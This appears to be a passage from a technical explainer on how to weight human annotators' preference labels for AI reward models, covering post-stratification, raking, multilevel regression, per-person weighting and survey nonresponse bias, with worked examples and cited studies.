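The weights are also based on the assumption that both responses in a labelled pair are independent draws from a known model. Actively selecting pairs with a rule such as DRTS, which is designed to pick a strong response and a weak one, breaks that assumption even though DRTS keeps every prompt. The correct weight must then also include the rule's probability of choosing that pair from the candidates.

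## Correcting for who gives the labels

The corrections so far rely on selection probabilities that a developer sets and can record, but nobody sets the probability that a particular person becomes an annotator. That person has to hear about the work, sign up, answer the first comparison and keep going, and their opinions can affect every step. Someone who distrusts AI, for instance, may never join an annotation platform. Pollsters have the same problem with people who don't answer, which they call non-response. They can't divide by an unknown probability, so they adjust the weights of the people who answered until the weighted group matches known facts about the population, usually from a census.

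### Post-stratification

Post-stratification sorts people into groups and gives each label from group $g$ the weight

$$w_g=\frac{P_g}{S_g},$$

where $P_g$ is the group's share of the target population and $S_g$ is its share of the labels. Suppose people under 40 are half of the population but give 70% of the labels. Their labels get a weight of $0.5/0.7=0.71$, and labels from older people get $0.5/0.3=1.67$. If younger people prefer the direct answer 80% of the time and older people 40%, the raw labels put its win rate at 68%, and the weighted labels put it at the correct 60%. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size is

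$$\frac{1}{0.7\times0.71^2+0.3\times1.67^2}=0.84$$

of the total, so 1,000 labels are worth about 840 from a simple random sample.

The method assumes that, within each group, the people who give labels have the same preferences on average as the people who don't. It therefore removes only the part of the bias that the groups explain, which may be small. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation study of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error.

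If everyone labels the same mix of prompts, a developer can multiply these weights by the inverse-probability weights for prompts. The precision losses multiply too, so the effective size of the lopsided sample of 1,000 labels would fall further, from 246 to about 207.

When annotators write their own prompts, giving some annotators more weight also changes how much each topic counts. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found that older people talked to language models about elections and travel more than younger people did, and that people in the United States asked about abortion more than people elsewhere did. Giving older annotators more weight would therefore also give more weight to elections and travel.

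### Raking

Post-stratifying on several characteristics at once requires the population share of every combination, such as people over 40 without a degree. Often only the separate totals for each characteristic are available, but these are enough for raking. Raking scales the weights to match the age shares, then scales them again to match the education shares, which shifts the age shares slightly, and repeats until both match.

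In this made-up example, half of the population is under 40 and half has a degree.

| Group | Annotators | Weighted count after raking | Population, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | 500 | 264 | 300 |
| Under 40, no degree | 200 | 236 | 200 |
| Over 40, degree | 200 | 236 | 200 |
| Over 40, no degree | 100 | 264 | 300 |

Raking gets the age and education totals right but still gives older people without degrees too little weight. It would be exact if a person's chance of becoming an annotator were an age factor multiplied by an education factor, but here older people without degrees join even less often than the two factors predict. The error does no harm if the effects of age and education on preferences are additive, because only the separate totals matter then.

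### Small cells and multilevel regression

Groups get small quickly when a developer combines several characteristics. Suppose 5% of 10,000 labels come from one ethnic group, 5% are in one language and 10% are about medicine. If the three are unrelated, the developer can expect 2.5 labels with that combination and has an 8% chance of getting none.

Real preference data also become sparse when split by group. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) splits votes on 15 language models by the voter's ethnic group. The smallest group cast 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each of the 105 possible pairs of models. A win rate based on 13 votes has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and splitting the votes further by age or topic would increase it.

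Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) handles small cells by borrowing information from the others. The analyst first fits a model in which each group's preferences depart from the overall average by some amount, and the data determine how large such departures usually are. The model then predicts the preferences in every cell, and the analyst averages the predictions using population shares. In the simplest version, the estimate for a cell with $n_g$ labels is

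$$\frac{n_g}{n_g+k}\,\bar y_g+\frac{k}{n_g+k}\,\bar y,$$

where $\bar y_g$ is the cell's own win rate, $\bar y$ is the overall one and $k$ is the variance of single labels divided by the variance between cells. If cells typically differ by 10 points, $k$ is about 24. Three labels that all favour the cautious answer would then move the estimated win rate of the direct answer from 60% to 53%, while a cell with 300 labels would rely almost entirely on its own data. MRP needs the same assumption about volunteers as post-stratification, and it also assumes that a small cell resembles the others in the way the model says.

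The closest application to AI preferences is HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 language models by 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, gave each model an overall score $\theta_i$ and an adjustment $u_{i,g}$ for each age, ethnic and political group. After fitting these with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties, they calculated a population score

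$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}}=\theta_i+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\sum_g w_g\,u_{i,g},$$

where $w_g$ is the group's share of the population. The adjustments add up, so the method needs only separate totals, as raking does, but it can't represent a preference found only among, say, older Hispanic Republicans.

Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. The overall rank of a model like this depends heavily on how the age groups are weighted.

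### Counting labels or counting people

The usual reward-model loss counts every label equally, so people who label more have more influence. Suppose 10 annotators give 500 labels each and 90 others give 20 each. The first 10 supply 74% of the labels. If they prefer the direct answer 90% of the time and the others prefer it 60% of the time, its win rate is 82% when every label counts equally and 63% when every person does. To count people equally, the developer divides each label's weight by the number of labels its annotator gave.

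Weighting each person equally can make the estimate more precise, because labels from one person are not independent. The Stanford slides list higher variance as a drawback of equal weights, and Kish's formula seems to support this, since it reduces these 6,800 labels to an effective sample of about 2,200. But the formula treats the labels as independent. If heavy contributors are no different on average, and annotators' personal win rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate has a standard error of 4.7 points when every label counts equally and 2.2 points when every person does, because equal label weights let 10 people's tastes dominate. In this example, weighting per person is more precise whenever the standard deviation of personal win rates is above about 4 points.

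According to the slides, asking productive people for labels more often can also create a feedback loop. In their example, an assistant for academic reviewers learns mostly from senior people with time to write long reviews. It becomes most useful to them, so they use it more and supply still more data. The example is only illustrative, and the slides don't measure the effect.

### Who labels the main preference datasets

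*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its own dataset, Community Alignment, with PRISM and with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) data.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
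| People in subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | none | 473 | 2,215 |
| Labels linked to individual annotators | no | yes | yes |

HH averages nearly 1,500 comparisons per annotator, but the published labels don't identify the annotators, so nobody outside Anthropic can weight them equally. PRISM avoided heavy contributors by asking each participant for six conversations. Its participants were born in 75 countries, but all speak English, and Kirk and colleagues say the sample still skews white, Western and educated. Even its census-matched samples for Britain and the United States differed somewhat from recent census figures.

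The annotators of Community Alignment live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues call its subsets "balanced" and reserve "representative" for a separate survey of 15,000 people that also matched education and region. A subset with the right number of women can still have far too many graduates.

### Do demographic weights change the model?

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested post-stratification on a text classifier. (Their PAIR is unrelated to the method of the same name for choosing solutions.) They simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of people, one quicker than the other to call a tweet offensive, and deleted half the labels from the quicker type. To restore the balance, they gave the quicker type's remaining labels a weight of 1.5 and the other type's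 a weight of 0.75, by duplicating some of the quicker type's labels. The classifier's probabilities were then about as accurate as if it had trained on the full, balanced labels. Neither the deletion nor the correction changed its yes-or-no accuracy much, and the method didn't help with hate speech, which was rare in the data.

Reward models will probably show the same pattern. In the example of younger and older annotators, weighting moves the win rate from 68% to 60%, which changes the size of the score difference but not the winner. A developer who checks only how often the reward model picks the right winner would conclude that the weights had no effect.

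Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) report the most direct test on preference data in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They used a lottery method that selects citizens' assemblies by drawing a panel that matches population quotas. From PRISM's annotators they drew one panel of 145 people that matched US adults on seven characteristics, and trained Llama models on that panel's preferences with DPO. They also trained on the preferences of all 1,394 annotators, weighting each annotator by the probability that the lottery would pick them. This probability is the right weight, rather than its inverse, because people from scarce groups have a high chance of a place on the panel.

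GPT-5.2 then judged the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with weights beat the one trained on unweighted data in 52% of comparisons, and the model trained on the panel alone beat it in 62%. Sana and colleagues conclude that collecting representative data works better than correcting the data later.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because both methods drew on the same collected labels. Sana and colleagues also prove that the weighted loss equals the panel loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, so the two methods have the same target. They trained the panel model on each of its 5,737 pairs about 20 times, compared with twice for the full data, but shortening its training didn't change the order of the results. Chance in the draw remains a possible explanation for the ten-point gap, because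 they trained on only one panel and the reported intervals reflect variation between test questions, not between panels. Training on ten different panels would show how much of the gap is due to chance. The modest gain from weighting also includes the effect of counting each person equally, which the unweighted model did not do.

Weights matter in testing as well. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that predict diabetes from a US health survey, one trained with survey weights and one without. The two looked identical in an unweighted test. In a weighted test, the weighted model scored slightly higher, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The paper also recommends keeping people from the same sampled cluster, such as a hospital, together when splitting data for training and testing. For a reward model, each annotator is such a cluster,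 so the test set should include only annotators who have no labels in the training set.

### One score for people who disagree

Even with perfect weights, a reward model gives each response a single score for people who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that if every pair of responses is equally common, a Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins. Borda count is a voting rule, so training a reward model in effect combines the annotators' preferences by vote.

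Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college and can mention the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the annotators come from richer families and lose 1 point of usefulness from the mention, while the other 20% gain 20 points. The average benefit is $0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times20=3.2$ points, but the mention wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to leave it out. Now suppose that 35% of the students who will use the assistant come from low-income families. Post-stratification raises the mention's win rate only to 35%, so the reward model still learns to leave it out. Reweighting corrects how much each group's answers count, but the answers are still averaged, and a comparison still doesn't record how much a person cares.

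More labels wouldn't help either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every response, but the Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition because it matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. They also warn that counting intensity gives the most power to the people with the most extreme preferences.

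One proposal is for the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response. On the HH data, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the spread of the predicted scores revealed the conflict even though the data didn't record which criterion each annotator had used. The spread doesn't show which people disagree, however. When each response was scored by the low end of its distribution, the model preferred the harmful response on 13% of jailbreak prompts, down from 25%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

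### Representative averages or separate rewards

The argument for a representative average is that a developer with one assistant has to settle on one behaviour, and giving everyone an equal say is a rule that people can check. To test what happens when only some people choose, Kirk and colleagues let randomly drawn panels pick a favourite language model and measured how well it suited everyone. Larger panels generally chose better, and the models chosen by panels of American men suited the whole US sample less well than those chosen by panels drawn from the full sample.

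The same experiment shows that a higher average can hide worse results for some groups. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the population slightly better on average than the models representative panels chose, but suited non-white people worse. No model was the top choice of more than 45% of participants, even when they saw only four at a time.

One alternative is to train for the group that the reward model serves worst, but the result depends on how "worst" is measured. In the example with 80% and 40% win rates, minimising the higher of the two groups' losses gives a predicted win rate of exactly 50%, so the reward model has no preference. Older people are more divided among themselves, which keeps their loss high whatever the model predicts, so minimising the higher loss pulls the prediction towards their 40%. Subtracting each group's unavoidable loss first gives 61%,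 close to the equal average. Neither figure depends on the size of the groups. If older people were 5% of the population, the representative average would be 78%, but the worst-group prediction after this subtraction would still be 61%. Whether this protects a minority fairly or gives it a veto is a question about values. Statistically, it makes the whole reward depend on the group with the fewest labels.

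Separate rewards avoid the compromise by learning 80% for one group and 40% for the other. They require enough labels from each group, and each user's group has to be known. Zhang and colleagues also found large differences in values within each of the five countries they studied, so a reward model for Brazil would still average over Brazilians who disagree. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a reward to each annotator from 20 comparisons, then lets a jury of these rewards vote. Its annotators were simulated people with six moral values each, so the test doesn't show whether 20 comparisons are enough for a real person. There also still has to be a fair way to choose the jury's members.

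### When volunteers differ from everyone else

All these weights rely on volunteers resembling non-volunteers in the same group. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) tests this assumption by comparing survey estimates with official records of the true figure. One survey, of Facebook users, collected about 250,000 responses a week on Covid-19 vaccination. *Weights and Methodology Brief for the COVID-19 Symptom Survey* (Barkay, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) describes its careful weighting, which included a model of who responds, post-stratification by state, age and gender, and limits on extreme weights. By May 2021 the survey still overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points.

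The error of an unweighted average is exactly

$$\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma,$$

where $N$ is the population, $n$ is the number of respondents, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether they respond. With 255 million adults, 250,000 responses and $\sigma=0.5$, a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of 16 points. A random sample of about 10 people would do as well, and Bradley and colleagues estimate that the actual survey was worth fewer than 10.

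The Facebook survey did not weight by education or race, which explains some of the error. But a Census Bureau survey that weighted by both was still 14 points too high in May. A third survey, with about 1,000 people per wave, recruited by post, gave internet access to people who had none, and had an error of about 4 points. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its March waves using only age and gender, as in the Facebook survey, the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Facebook. Recruitment therefore mattered more than the choice of weighting variables, although two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the official figure.

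If people who volunteer to label AI responses like direct answers 10 points more than others of the same age, post-stratifying by age does not reduce that 10-point error. Official records can reveal this kind of error in vaccination surveys, but there are no official records of which AI responses people prefer.

When people's answers affect their chance of responding, the selection is non-ignorable, and correcting it requires a model of that effect. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs et al., 2026) estimates such a model for US election surveys and finds correlations between responding and the answer given that range from about zero to 0.5. When few people respond, the result depends heavily on the model's assumed form. It helps to have a variable that affects whether people respond but not what they think, such as the number of contact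 attempts. A developer could create such a variable by randomly varying annotators' pay or the number of reminders they receive, and then check whether the reluctant annotators prefer different responses.

### Groups and opinions with no labels

If a group gives no labels, $S_g$ is zero and its weight is undefined. Barkay and colleagues left such groups out and rescaled the rest, and in 44 countries they dropped regional corrections because samples were too small or uneven. MRP would fill the gap with a guess based on other groups. Reporting a range avoids this guess. If the missing group is 10% of the population and everyone else prefers the direct answer 60% of the time, the true figure is between 54% and 64%.

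Opinions can also be missing because no response expressed them. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models. In 60–80% of cases, four attempts at the same prompt produced no response reflecting traditional values, or none reflecting concern for security. An annotator who wanted such a response could not choose one, however much weight the developer gave that annotator. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share of prompts with a traditional option from 15% to 60%.

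The way a developer asks the question also affects the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts of the same labelling task. People labelled tweets as hate speech 27% of the time when the hate-speech question appeared on the same screen as the task's other question, and 34% of the time when they answered the hate-speech question for all their tweets first. The groups were similar and judged the same tweets, so demographic weighting could not have removed the difference.
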